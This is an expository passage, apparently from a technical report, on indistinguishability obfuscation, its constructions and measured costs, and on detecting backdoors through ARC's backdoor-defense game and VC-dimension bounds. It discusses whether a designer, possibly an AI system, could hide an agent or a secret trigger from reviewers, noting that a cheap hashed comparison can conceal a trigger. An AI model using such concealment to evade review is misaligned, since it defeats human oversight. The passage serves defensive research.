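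The private-key scheme from Barak's impossibility proof encrypts a bit b as (r, f_K(r) ⊕ b), where r is a random string and f_K is a pseudorandom function. If the owner published an obfuscated version of this procedure, with K inside it, and let users choose r, the scheme would be useless. An eavesdropper who intercepted a message could run the published program on the same r with b = 0, read off f_K(r), and decrypt the message.

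Sahai and Waters prevent this with a *pseudorandom generator*, a procedure G that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. Say that G turns 128 bits into 256. The published program works as follows:

1. It takes a bit b and a 128-bit string s, which the sender picks at random.
2. It computes r = G(s).
3. It outputs (r, f_K(r) ⊕ b).

The owner, who has K, decrypts by computing f_K(r) and undoing the flip. An eavesdropper sees r but doesn't know s, and would need s to make the published program use the same r.

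This is promising but not yet a proof, because the published program contains K and iO isn't guaranteed to hide it. The proof needs a *puncturable* pseudorandom function. With such a function, the owner can take the key K and any input r* and produce a punctured key that computes f_K correctly on every input except r*. The value f_K(r*) must still look random to someone who has only the punctured key.

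Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali published a suitable function in 1986. It uses a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its input. K sits at the top of a binary tree. At each level, the generator is applied to the current string, and the left half of the result goes to the left branch and the right half to the right branch. The bits of the function's input decide which branches to follow, 0 for left and 1 for right, and the string at the end of the path is the output. Here we need only one bit, so we can take the first bit of that string.

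To puncture this function at the 3-bit input 101, the owner hands out the strings at positions 0, 11 and 100 in the tree. From the string at 0, anyone can compute the outputs for the four inputs that begin with 0. The string at 11 gives the outputs for 110 and 111, and the string at 100 is itself the output for 100. Together, the three strings cover all eight inputs except 101. For 256-bit inputs, a punctured key consists of 256 strings of 128 bits each, or 4 kilobytes in all.

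Suppose an eavesdropper has the published program and a ciphertext (r*, f_K(r*) ⊕ b), and wants to learn b. Sahai and Waters change what the eavesdropper sees step by step until the ciphertext contains no information about b, and show that the eavesdropper can't notice any of the changes.

1. Choose r* as a truly random 256-bit string instead of computing it as G(s). If the eavesdropper noticed, they would have broken the generator. There are 2²⁵⁶ strings of this length and G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of them, so the probability that r* is one of them is at most 2⁻¹²⁸.
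2. Replace K in the published program with the key punctured at r*. Since G never produces r*, the program never has to compute f_K(r*), and its answers do not change on any input. The original and the punctured program therefore compute the same function. With padding to make them the same size, iO guarantees that the eavesdropper can't tell their obfuscated forms apart.
3. Replace f_K(r*) in the ciphertext with a random bit. The eavesdropper's program now contains only the punctured key, so f_K(r*) already looked random to them.

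The ciphertext is now b combined with a fresh coin toss, and no one can learn b from that. Each change affects the eavesdropper's chance of success by a negligible amount, so their chance against the real scheme is negligibly close to one half.

The punctured program exists only in the proof, and the owner publishes the version with the full key. The proof shows only that the published code doesn't help anyone learn the value of f_K that protects a particular message, not that the code hides all of K.

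Some private-key schemes reveal their keys through any working code. Sahai and Waters avoid these by choosing a scheme that suits the obfuscator. The owner needs iO and one-way functions, and can build the generator and the puncturable function from the one-way functions. Komargodski and colleagues showed that the owner can replace the assumption that one-way functions exist with the weaker assumption about NP problems.

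### Programs that accept inputs of any length

The guarantees so far apply to circuits. Converting an ordinary program into a circuit limits the length of its inputs, and the circuit grows with the program's running time. It would be better to obfuscate the program itself, so that the result works on inputs of any length.

The difficulty is proving that such an obfuscator is secure. A common method is to change one program into the other one input at a time, as Sahai and Waters did for the single string r*, and show that no single change is noticeable. For 800-bit inputs this means 2⁸⁰⁰ changes, so each must be less noticeable than one part in 2⁸⁰⁰ or the total could be large. Designers can achieve this by assuming very strong security and increasing the security parameter with the input length. If the input length has no limit, no fixed security parameter is large enough.

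Jain and Jin found a way around this in 2022 for programs whose equivalence has a certain kind of mathematical proof. For example, we can check that the two formulas for x² − 1 agree on all 256 8-bit inputs. We can't check every input when the numbers can be any length, but a few lines of algebra prove that the formulas always agree. In the argument for security, we can follow the steps of this proof and change one program into the other a small piece at a time. The number of changes depends on the length of the proof, not on the number of possible inputs.

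The proof has to be possible in *PV*, a logical theory introduced by Stephen Cook. PV covers only functions computable in polynomial time, so it is much weaker than ordinary mathematics, but it is strong enough to prove the usual laws of arithmetic. The method needs to turn a PV proof that two programs agree into a proof about circuits for each input length, and the length of the resulting proof is polynomial in the input length. A proof in a stronger theory might rely on a general principle that has no such short translation.

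The obfuscator works on one program at a time, so it doesn't need to see a proof of equivalence, but a proof must exist. The guarantee doesn't cover two programs whose equivalence PV can't prove, or two that differ on even one input, such as a harmless program and a copy with a single trigger. Boyle and colleagues' theorem about few differing inputs is for circuits. They also obtain obfuscators for ordinary programs, including those without a limit on input length, but for these they assume extractability obfuscation, which is stronger than iO.

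Until recently, the constructions based on PV proofs needed iO for circuits to be *subexponentially* hard to break, meaning that it must resist even attackers whose running time grows exponentially with a fractional power of the security parameter. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gives the first construction that needs only *polynomially* hard iO, which must resist only efficient attackers, along with other standard assumptions. Its technique can reprogram an obfuscated randomized function on all its inputs at once, whereas Sahai and Waters alter a program's behavior on one input. The main tool is function secret sharing, which splits a function into parts whose outputs combine to give the right answer, although no single part reveals the function.

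They also replace iO in the construction with a variant that is *efficiently falsifiable*, meaning that a referee could efficiently check whether somebody had broken it. With ordinary iO, someone who claims a break presents two programs and shows a way to tell their obfuscated forms apart. The referee must also check that the two programs compute the same function, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this for arbitrary circuits.

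## How indistinguishability obfuscation is built, and what it costs

All these guarantees depend on whether an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator can be built. For twelve years after Barak and colleagues proposed the idea, nobody had a candidate. Sanjam Garg and five colleagues published the first in 2013, but it relied on a new tool that attackers soon learned to break. Cryptographers have since built obfuscators whose security rests on the hardness of problems with a much longer history, but they are far too slow to use.

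### The first candidate and its weak point

Garg and colleagues started with shallow circuits, which have few layers of gates. They turned such a circuit into a series of steps, each with two matrices. At each step the user reads one input bit and takes the first matrix if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The product of the chosen matrices is one fixed matrix if the circuit outputs 0 and a different one if it outputs 1.

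An inspector who could read the matrices could work out the circuit. The obfuscator therefore multiplies them by random matrices that cancel out in the full product, and encodes every number with a *multilinear map*, which hides the numbers but still lets anyone add them, multiply them a limited number of times, and test whether the final result is zero. For deeper circuits, the user runs the circuit on encrypted data with fully homomorphic encryption. The obfuscated program then only checks a proof that the user did this correctly and decrypts the answer.

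The multilinear maps were the weak point. In the early ones, the test for zero produced a small number that depended on the secrets used in the encoding. Each successful test gave an attacker an equation involving those secrets, and with enough equations the attacker could solve for the secrets. Cryptographers call this a *zeroizing attack*. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) observes that every earlier construction needed new assumptions made specifically for it, and that attackers broke several of these assumptions.

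Some multilinear maps may still be secure. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Ring Key-Homomorphic Weak PRFs* (Montgomery and Patranabis, 2025) shows how to build iO from a map that Ma and Zhandry proposed in 2018. Montgomery and Patranabis know of no attack that breaks this map. But it has had only a few years of scrutiny, so it is a weaker basis for iO than a problem that many people have tried to solve for other reasons.

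### Four problems with a longer history

Jain and colleagues proved that iO for all circuits exists if four problems are hard:

- *Learning with errors* (LWE) is the problem that Wichs and Zirdelis also used, in which every equation is slightly off.
- *Learning parity with noise* (LPN) also involves many linear equations, but most of them are exactly right and a few are completely wrong. Suppose there are 10,000 unknowns and one equation in 100 is wrong. An attacker who picks 10,000 equations and hopes they are all right succeeds with probability 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The problem goes back to work on error-correcting codes in the 1950s. The version used here has numbers modulo a large prime.
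- A *local pseudorandom generator* stretches n random bits into n^(1+τ) bits that look random, for some τ above 0, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits. If τ is 0.1, a million bits become about 4 million. Goldreich proposed such generators in 2000.
- The *SXDH* assumption concerns *bilinear maps*. A designer can hide a number x by publishing gˣ in a group where discrete logarithms are hard to compute. Given one number hidden in this way in one group and another in a second group, a bilinear map produces their product, hidden in a third group. The assumption is that, in each of the first two groups, someone who sees gˣ and gʸ can't tell gˣʸ from gᶻ for a random z.

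All four problems must be subexponentially hard to solve.

The same three researchers removed LWE from the list in 2022. They also switched to bilinear maps that take both inputs from the same group. SXDH fails for such maps, because anyone can use the map to check whether a given element is gˣʸ, so they rely on the related Decisional Linear assumption. *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025) lists the current requirements as the Decisional Linear assumption, LPN over large fields, and local generators. A version of LPN in which each equation involves only a few unknowns can replace the local generators.

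Cryptographers introduced these problems for purposes unrelated to obfuscation, so many people have had reasons to attack them. The construction also provides witness encryption. The results of Bitansky and colleagues that assume iO or witness encryption therefore now depend on the same few problems.

It would be better still to build iO from one-way functions alone. Mahmoody and colleagues ruled out one natural way to do this, in which the construction and its proof use the one-way function only by running it. Their result assumes that one-way functions exist and that a widely believed statement about complexity classes is true, according to *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, 2026).

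### From a simple generator to an obfuscated circuit

A bilinear map can multiply two hidden numbers but not three, so the scheme's computations on hidden numbers can only use products of two. This is difficult even for a local generator in which each output bit depends on five seed bits. In ordinary arithmetic, the XOR of two bits a and b is a + b − 2ab, so the formula for an output bit can contain a product of all five seed bits.

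Jain and colleagues solve this by changing what goes into the seed:

1. Let σ be the seed of the local generator. The designer picks a short secret list of numbers, s, and publishes a random matrix A and the list b = sA + e + σ. The entries of e are zero in most places and random in a few. If LPN is hard, b looks random and σ stays hidden.
2. Subtracting sA from b gives σ + e, which is the right seed in most places. We can use this to calculate most of the generator's outputs, but the formula contains products of up to five entries of s. The designer therefore computes all products of up to three entries in advance. Every product of five is then a product of two stored numbers. If s has 100 entries, there are about 177,000 stored products, which is acceptable if the generator produces many millions of bits.
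3. A few outputs are still wrong because of e. Suppose we arrange a million outputs in a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 and ten of them are wrong. The corrections form a grid with only ten nonzero entries, and any such grid is the product of a 1,000 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 1,000 matrix. The designer stores these 20,000 numbers instead of a million, and each correction is again a sum of products of two stored numbers.

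The resulting generator has a seed with a public part (A and b) and a short private part. Computing its output requires only products of two private numbers. The output looks random even to someone who has the public part.

This generator makes it possible to build *functional encryption*, in which someone who has the key for a function f and an encryption of x can compute f(x) but learns nothing else about x. In the 2020 construction, an LWE-based scheme does most of the computing on encrypted data. Its result contains a small error that would reveal something about x, so the construction adds random-looking noise to hide it. The generator produces this noise from a short seed in the encrypted message, and the bilinear map does the final multiplications. Because the seed is short, encrypting x takes much less work than computing f.

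The last step turns functional encryption and a circuit C into an obfuscated circuit. For 3-bit inputs, the designer publishes four keys and one encrypted message that contains C and an empty string. To run the program on 101, the user proceeds as follows:

1. The first key turns the message into two new ones, containing C with the string 0 and C with the string 1. The user keeps the one for 1.
2. The second key turns this into messages for 10 and 11, and the user keeps the one for 10.
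3. The third key gives messages for 100 and 101, and the user keeps the one for 101.
4. The fourth key runs C on 101 and reveals the output.

The user never sees C and learns only the output for one input at the end of each path. If two circuits compute the same function, these outputs are the same for both, so functional encryption hides which circuit the messages contain. But the number of paths doubles with each input bit, and the proof must cover all of them. Jain and colleagues can build functional encryption from polynomial hardness, but they need subexponential hardness to get from there to iO.

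The chain also takes a lot of computation, because the user has to run the encryption algorithm inside the decryption algorithm once for every input bit (Suegami 2025, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*).

### Quantum attacks and lattice replacements

A large enough quantum computer could use an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 to compute discrete logarithms efficiently, recovering x from gˣ. Constructions based on bilinear maps would then no longer be secure. A reviewer who suspected that a designer had used one of these constructions could keep the file until such a computer existed, but this wouldn't help with a decision due now.

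LWE belongs to a family of problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows an efficient quantum attack on it, so most attempts to find a replacement start from LWE. The usual goal is xiO, a weaker kind of obfuscator for circuits whose inputs are short enough that one could write out a full table of outputs. An xiO obfuscator may take as long as writing the table would, but the obfuscated circuit must be noticeably shorter than the table. LWE is enough to turn xiO into full iO.

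Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, describe the usual method, which Brakerski and three colleagues proposed in 2020:

1. The obfuscator encrypts the circuit with fully homomorphic encryption under a key s.
2. The user runs the encrypted circuit on every input and gets an encrypted table of outputs.
3. To decrypt the table, one multiplies s by a matrix L, which the user can compute, and rounds the result. The obfuscator therefore publishes s in a hidden form, C = RB + E + Encode(s). Here B is a public matrix, R is a secret random one and E contains small errors. If LWE is hard, C looks random.
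4. The user multiplies C by L, which gives approximately (LR)B plus the table.
5. The obfuscator also publishes LR as a hint, so that the user can subtract (LR)B and read the table.

This saves space because, for a 1,000 by 1,000 table, the hint and B have sizes proportional to 1,000 + 1,000, while the table has a million entries. But anyone who knows L and LR can solve for R, recover s and decrypt the circuit. Later proposals therefore disguise the hint, and their security depends on new assumptions that the disguised hint does not reveal too much.

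Hsieh and colleagues compiled the record of these assumptions. In the table, an attack breaks the assumption itself, while a counterexample breaks a particular scheme that the assumption covers.

| Assumption | Result | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Circular shielded randomness security | Counterexample (2021) | The hints |
| Homomorphic pseudorandom LWE samples | Counterexample (2021) | Errors that the hints expose |
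| Subspace flooding | Attack (2023) | The hints |
| Private-coin evasive LWE | Counterexample (2025) | Errors that the hints expose |

The two proposals from 2025 try to avoid both weak points. In the scheme of Hsieh and colleagues, the user can already compute an encryption of zero from the other published data. The hint is a random *opening* of this encryption, which means a choice of randomness that would produce it. Because the opening fits exactly rather than approximately, multiplying it by the published key reveals nothing new about the errors. Hsieh and colleagues also prove that the hints by themselves look random, so an attacker would have to combine them with the rest of the data in a more complicated way. They say it is unclear how existing attack techniques could do this.

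Cini and colleagues choose the matrix B so that many different hints work, and they publish one at random. B contains a secret short vector that lets the obfuscator find these hints. Under NTRU, an older lattice assumption, nobody else can tell B from a random matrix. But the security of the whole obfuscator depends on a new assumption, Equivocal LWE, and Cini and colleagues suggest targets for further attacks on it.

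Both assumptions were still very new in 2026, and the record of their predecessors is a good reason for caution. That August, Barhoush and colleagues described post-quantum iO for ordinary circuits as open "in both directions". Nobody has built it from standard assumptions or shown that this is impossible by the usual kind of proof.

### Obfuscating pseudorandom functions

An obfuscator that works only on pseudorandom functions may be enough to hide arbitrary circuits. To hide a circuit C, the designer takes a public hash function H and obfuscates the program that outputs C(x) ⊕ H(x). If the outputs of H look random, so do the outputs of this program, and the obfuscator should work on it. The user runs the program, computes H(x) separately, and XORs the two results to recover C(x).

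The obfuscated program must contain the code of H, but the proof requires H's outputs to look random to everyone, and they don't look random to someone who has the code. The *pseudorandom oracle model* avoids this problem by assuming a public facility that runs a pseudorandom function for anyone without revealing its key. The designer can still write the function's code into a program. In practice, the designer would use an ordinary hash function and hope that attackers gain nothing from knowing its code.

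Jain, Lin, Luo and Wichs introduced this model in 2023 and used it, together with functional encryption, to build an ideal obfuscator for all circuits. Such an obfuscator would be a virtual black box, which Barak and colleagues proved impossible for real programs, so a proof in this model is only partial evidence of security.

Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, give two versions of the argument. In the pseudorandom oracle model, they build xiO for all circuits from LWE, but prove it secure only against attackers without quantum computers. Without the model, they build full iO that is also secure against quantum computers, from LWE and a form of iO for pseudorandom functions, both subexponentially secure. Nobody has yet built that form of iO from standard assumptions. The result gives cryptographers a narrower problem to solve,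 but a designer can't use it yet.

Barhoush and colleagues prove a negative result about obfuscating programs that run on quantum computers. Assuming that a certain quantum problem is hard, they show that no proof of a restricted type can base iO for quantum circuits on a *falsifiable* assumption, meaning one whose breaks a referee can efficiently check. Most standard assumptions in cryptography are falsifiable. The restrictions on the proof are significant. For example, it may use an attacker only by sending it ordinary, honestly produced messages, all prepared in advance. The result also doesn't cover obfuscators whose output is a quantum state.

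The same technique can't work for ordinary circuits. Jain and colleagues have already built iO for them from falsifiable assumptions, so a similar negative result would imply that at least one of those assumptions is false. AI agents run on ordinary computers, so the quantum result has little bearing on whether somebody could hide one.

### Measured costs

In *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, Apon, Huang and colleagues (2014) used multilinear maps to obfuscate a password check with a 16-bit input. On a machine with 32 processor cores, obfuscation took about 7 hours and produced a 31-gigabyte program that took about 3 hours to run. A table of all 65,536 outputs would have taken 8 kilobytes and satisfied the definition of iO perfectly.

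They also chose a low security level of 52 bits, which means an attack should take about 2⁵² operations. The same machine could do this in about 39 hours, at a billion operations per second on each core. Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015), in *Idea*, implemented the original algorithm of Garg and colleagues and concluded that it was far from practical.

iO remained slow after the move to better assumptions. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) described the result of Jain and colleagues as a theoretical breakthrough, but estimated that simple calculations would take several days and require enormous blocks of code.

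The most serious attempt to improve on this is Machina iO, a project of the Ethereum Foundation's research group PSE. Its researchers developed a lattice-based scheme called Diamond iO and wrote a partial implementation. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, based on an interview with the team, reports that obfuscating a circuit with 4 input bits, and therefore only 16 possible inputs, can take over 6 hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file.

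Even these figures are too favorable. Suegami listed in his 2025 talk what the implementation lacked:

- It encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit.
- It supported only linear operations on homomorphically encrypted data.
- It left out the hash function needed to turn an obfuscator for pseudorandom functions into one for all circuits.
- It used a pseudorandom function that the team could not prove secure.
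- Its parameters might have been too optimistic about security.

In *Diamond iO* (2025, revised June 2026), Suegami, Bottazzi and Park replace the repeated encryption in the step from functional encryption to iO with matrix multiplications. They estimate that this makes the step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, so that it takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total running time. Almost all the remaining time goes into decrypting with the functional encryption scheme.

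By these estimates, if the improved step took just one nanosecond, the total would be at least 10³³ nanoseconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ years, which is roughly two million times the age of the universe. The partial implementation finished in hours because it left out much of the work and used weaker parameters.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin reached a similar conclusion. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* quotes him calling the running time "literally galactic", with some schemes expected to run longer than the lifetime of the universe. He also suggested that researchers and AI tools could now reduce the running time by orders of magnitude.

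Diamond iO also has a security problem. It relies on private-coin evasive LWE, one of the assumptions in the table above, and on a new assumption called all-product LWE. Suegami argues that changes to the scheme can prevent the recent attacks, for instance by rounding some values or using an honestly designed pseudorandom function.

PSE's *Machina iO*, a roadmap for 2026, sets the goal of obfuscating and running a program with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter, and lists the whole project as 10 percent complete. In another, more cautious version of the roadmap, PSE allows for presenting either a demonstration at about this size or only "its concrete estimation".

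### Faster methods without a proof

Another approach, *local mixing*, repeatedly replaces small pieces of a circuit with different ones that do the same thing, until the original structure is hard to recognize. Hsieh and colleagues note that nobody knows of a quantum attack on it, but that nobody has shown that breaking it would require solving a simple, well-defined hard problem. They warn that trusting such methods risks "security by obscurity".

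Obfustopia, an implementation of local mixing, came with a $10,000 prize for anyone who could simplify an obfuscated program. The program took 64 bits as input, changed them step by step without loops or branches, and returned 64 bits. *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* describes the solver's successful attack. A smaller equivalent program makes it much easier to see what the designer wanted to hide. The break doesn't show that local mixing fails with other settings, but this program already accepted 16 times as many input bits as the circuit that Machina iO obfuscated. For now, a designer has to choose between a method with a security proof and a faster one without.

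### Whether iO could hide an agent today

An agent program is much larger than anything in these experiments. A small language model might have 7 billion 16-bit weights, which take up 14 gigabytes before obfuscation. To produce one token, a word or part of a word, it performs about 7 billion multiplications. A 16-bit multiplication takes over a thousand gates, so the circuit for a single token has roughly 10¹³ gates. Its input would include the user's text, and even an 800-bit sentence is far longer than the 4-bit input in the Machina iO experiment.

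In theory, a designer doesn't have to write out the whole circuit. Jain and colleagues point out that their assumptions also give iO for ordinary programs with a limit on the input length. The size of the obfuscated program then depends on the length of the original code, not on its running time. However, the weights are part of that code, so the obfuscator would still have to process all 14 gigabytes. Running the obfuscated program would also take the user far more computation than running the original model.

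Anyone submitting an agent for review today is therefore extremely unlikely to have hidden all of it with a published form of iO that has a security proof. The reviewer would also notice, since the program would be enormous and would not finish its first answer. Hiding only a small part of the agent would still be impractical, because even a module that accepts a single sentence has 200 times as many input bits as the Machina iO circuit. A designer could use local mixing or simpler tricks instead, but would have no proof that the result is hard to understand.

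This estimate covers only published methods. A designer may know a much faster one, and that possibility deserves more weight if the designer is an AI system that is stronger at mathematics than the reviewer's own experts. In about 16 months of public work on Diamond iO, a small team cut the estimated computation for one stage by a factor of at least 2¹¹⁸, so existing estimates are a poor guide to the minimum computation needed.

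The heavy computing resources iO requires also offer little reassurance to a reviewer looking for a secret trigger, because a designer can hide a long, random trigger without iO. A simple hashed comparison does this with a few dozen bytes of storage and runs in microseconds.

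## Detecting a backdoor in a design one can read

A backdoor does nothing until somebody sends the input that triggers it, and at that moment the reviewer's own software could examine the input too, even if the reviewer couldn't work out the trigger beforehand. A reviewer can therefore ask two questions. The static question is whether a design contains a backdoor at all, which a reviewer would like to settle before anyone uses it. The run-time question is whether an input that has just arrived is triggering a backdoor. Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture at MIT, similarly separates "offline" defenses, which process a whole model in advance, from "online" ones, which act on each input.

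*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspector can tell some backdoored models from clean ones, even with a complete description of the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a restricted class of deep networks in which even unlimited computing power would help an inspector little. The backdoor in that paper is of a different kind, and makes very different inputs give unusually similar outputs.

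The run-time question can be much easier. The 64-bit function from earlier reports whether an odd number of 1s fall in a secret set of positions, except on one random input α, where its answer is reversed. A defender can work out the secret set from about a hundred random examples and then calculate the correct answer for any input. When the attacker submits α, the design's answer differs from the calculated one, and the defender raises an alarm without having had to search for α.

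### The backdoor game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, turn the run-time question into a game. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center, or ARC. The game concerns a class F of functions that take n bits and answer 0 or 1, and a small number ε, the largest disagreement rate the attacker may cause. It has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over the inputs and an original function f from F.
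2. A random draw from D picks the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of the inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f\* with the trigger. The defender must accept in the clean case and reject in the backdoored one.

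The defender has white-box access to the function and can draw as many random examples from D as time allows, each with the function's output. If the attacker breaks the rules in step 3, the defender wins the backdoored case automatically. A defender can win half the time by guessing. The class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

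In a review, f would be the harmless design the reviewer hoped to receive, and f\* the same design with a backdoor. D would describe the inputs in ordinary use, and F would contain every function a submission in the permitted format could compute. The defender can't compare f with f\*. The game also assumes the attacker has only one chance to alter the design and can't tamper with the defender's checks afterwards.

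Real designs give answers longer than a single 0 or 1. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests reading a model's output one bit at a time and ignoring bits that don't matter, such as those that reflect only word choice. Christiano and colleagues also give a version for numerical outputs, in which the squared difference between f and f\* must average at most ε over D, but the two outputs must differ by at least 1 on the trigger.

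### Why a random draw picks the trigger

If the attacker could choose the trigger, defense would be impossible in general. Christiano and colleagues use a class of password checks to show that even letting the attacker see a random trigger before choosing f can leave the defender with little chance of success. Each function in the class outputs 1 on a single n-bit password and 0 on everything else, and D gives all inputs the same probability.

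Under the actual rules, the attacker must choose a check f before the trigger x\* is drawn. The password of f will almost certainly not be x\*, so f outputs 0 on x\* and f\* must output 1. Only the check whose password is x\* does this. The defender can therefore reject whenever the output is 1 and will almost always win, because a clean check outputs 1 on a random input with probability only 2⁻ⁿ.

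Now suppose the attacker sees x\* first. The attacker makes x\* the password of the original check and gives f\* a different random password. The two checks disagree on only two inputs out of 2ⁿ, and x\* is one of them. Whichever case the coin selects, the defender receives a check with a random password and an unrelated random input, which the check rejects. The two cases are statistically identical, so even unlimited computing power can't distinguish them. The attacker has removed an existing backdoor from f and presented the result as f\*.

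The order of the steps prevents this. That order fits an attacker who tampers with an existing design or has to use a randomly generated password. It fits less well for a designer who writes everything from scratch and can shape the normal behavior around a chosen trigger, or for a trained system that learned by itself when to misbehave. A proof that a class is defendable gives no guarantee in those last two cases.

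### Learning from random examples

The defender's chances depend on how easily one can learn functions in F from examples. A standard measure of this is the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, some function in the class gives exactly those answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

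The class of password checks has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single input, because one check accepts it and another rejects it, but it can't shatter two, because no check accepts both. The class of 64-bit functions with secret sets has dimension 64. The answer to an input with a single 1 shows whether that position is in the secret set, so every pattern of answers to the 64 such inputs is possible. The class can't shatter 65 inputs, since that would take 2⁶⁵ functions and there are only 2⁶⁴. Similarly, if the permitted format describes every design in at most 1,000 bits, the VC dimension is at most about 1,000.

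The usual definition of learning in this setting is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives random inputs from D with their correct answers and must produce a function that predicts the answers to new inputs. For any function in F and any D, the predictions must be wrong on at most a chosen share of inputs from D, except with a small chosen probability. F is *efficiently PAC learnable* if the learner's running time is polynomial in n and in the reciprocals of that share and that probability. Unlike the exact learners described earlier, a PAC learner can't choose its examples and may make some errors.

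### Defenders with unlimited time

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the VC dimension determines the answer almost completely. Christiano and colleagues prove, in their Theorem 4.1, that if F has a large VC dimension d, the best possible confidence is

the larger of 1/2 and 1 − c·d·ε,

where c stays between two fixed constants. Their proof puts it between roughly 1/2 and 15. So the defender does well if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If ε is much larger, the defender may do no better than guessing.

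The defense relearns the function from small samples of its own behavior, closely following a method that Hanneke and colleagues developed for poisoned training data. Suppose that d is 1,000 and that f and f\* disagree on at most one input in a million. When an input x′ arrives, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 200,000 random inputs and record the design's answers to them.
2. Use these examples to predict the answer to x′, without looking at the design's own answer.
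3. Repeat both steps r times with fresh samples.
4. Reject x′ if more than half of the predictions differ from the design's answer.

The defender makes the predictions with an algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. Given m − 1 random examples, its prediction for a new random input is wrong with probability at most d/m, which here is 1,000/200,001, or about 0.5 percent.

If the design is clean, at most 0.5 percent of the votes are wrong on average. More than half of the votes can therefore be wrong in at most 1 percent of cases, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.5 percent.

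If the design has a backdoor, the defender wants the votes to predict f's answer. A sample can mislead the algorithm if it includes an input on which f and f\* disagree, which happens with probability at most 20 percent. The vote can fail only if at least a quarter of the samples contain such an input, or if the algorithm gets at least a quarter of its predictions wrong even when given f's own answers. Because the samples are independent, the probability of the first case is at most e^(−r/200). The probability of the second is at most 4 × 0.5 percent, or 2 percent.

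Since the coin makes the two cases equally likely, the defender's total chance of failure is at most about

½ × 1% + ½ × 2% + ½ × e^(−r/200) = 1.5% + ½ × e^(−r/200).

With 2,000 votes, the last term is about 0.002 percent, and the defender will have run the design on 400 million random inputs. More votes would reduce the last term but not the 1.5 percent, because an input that is hard to predict from one sample may be hard to predict from all of them.

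Larger samples would make each prediction more accurate but would also be more likely to include altered answers. A sample of a million could contain one about 63 percent of the time, and a majority vote would then no longer be safe.

The defense also depends on the trigger being drawn at random. The Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth guarantee is for random inputs, and it applies to x\* only because x\* was drawn after the attacker committed to f. An attacker who could choose the trigger might pick an input on which the algorithm usually gets f wrong.

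### Why no defender can do much better

The 64-bit functions also show why the defender needs ε to be small compared with 1/d. Suppose the attacker makes D uniform over the 64 inputs that have a single 1, and picks the secret set at random. If the trigger drawn from D has its 1 in position 17, the attacker adds position 17 to the secret set, or removes it if it was already there. This changes the answer on one of the 64 inputs, so it is within the rules if ε is 1/64. Whichever way the coin falls, the defender receives a completely random set and a random position, and can only guess.

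If ε is one in a million, this attack rarely works. The attacker can give at most 63 inputs a probability of one in a million each, and must put nearly all the remaining probability on the last one, which is too common to alter. So the draw picks an alterable trigger only 63 times in a million. For the class of dimension 1,000 in the worked example, a similar attack makes every defense fail at least about 0.05 percent of the time. The lowest failure rate the defender can guarantee is therefore between 0.05 and 1.5 percent.

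### The cost of relearning and of false alarms

ARC calls relearning and voting "distillation plus ensembling" and regards it as a form of regularization, because it favors functions typical of the class over peculiar ones. If ε is small compared with 1/d, the attacker has to choose a peculiar f\*, and the relearned functions are unlikely to reproduce its peculiarity.

Christiano and colleagues offer another method that needs no voting. The defender picks a random function h from F, with a probability that falls exponentially with how often h disagrees with the given design, and rejects x′ if h and the design give different answers. Because f and f\* agree almost everywhere, swapping one for the other changes the probability of picking any particular h by at most a constant factor. The attacker therefore can't gain much by tailoring f\* to the trigger. With suitable starting weights for the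 functions in F, the bound on the failure rate is about log(1/(dε)) times the previous bound. Christiano and colleagues hope approximations of this method will need less computation in practice, since one could look for functions near the given design instead of learning from scratch.

For large designs, even the number of examples needed is a serious obstacle. ARC notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with 7 billion parameters, keeping the bound at 1.5 percent requires ε to be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. A random 100-bit trigger easily meets this condition because it is far rarer than that among random inputs, but the defender would need about 1.4 trillion examples for each vote. ARC calls such theoretical bounds notoriously weak for networks, so fewer examples might be enough in practice.

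False alarms are another problem. Half of the inputs the defender sees in the game are triggers, but almost none would be in ordinary use. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a design that receives a million harmless inputs a day could set off up to 10,000 false alarms daily. This may be acceptable if the system can decline those inputs, but not if someone has to investigate each one. Against an attacker who can alter only one input in a billion, the defender could reduce the limit to 10 false alarms a day by using samples of 200 million.

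### Defenders with limited time

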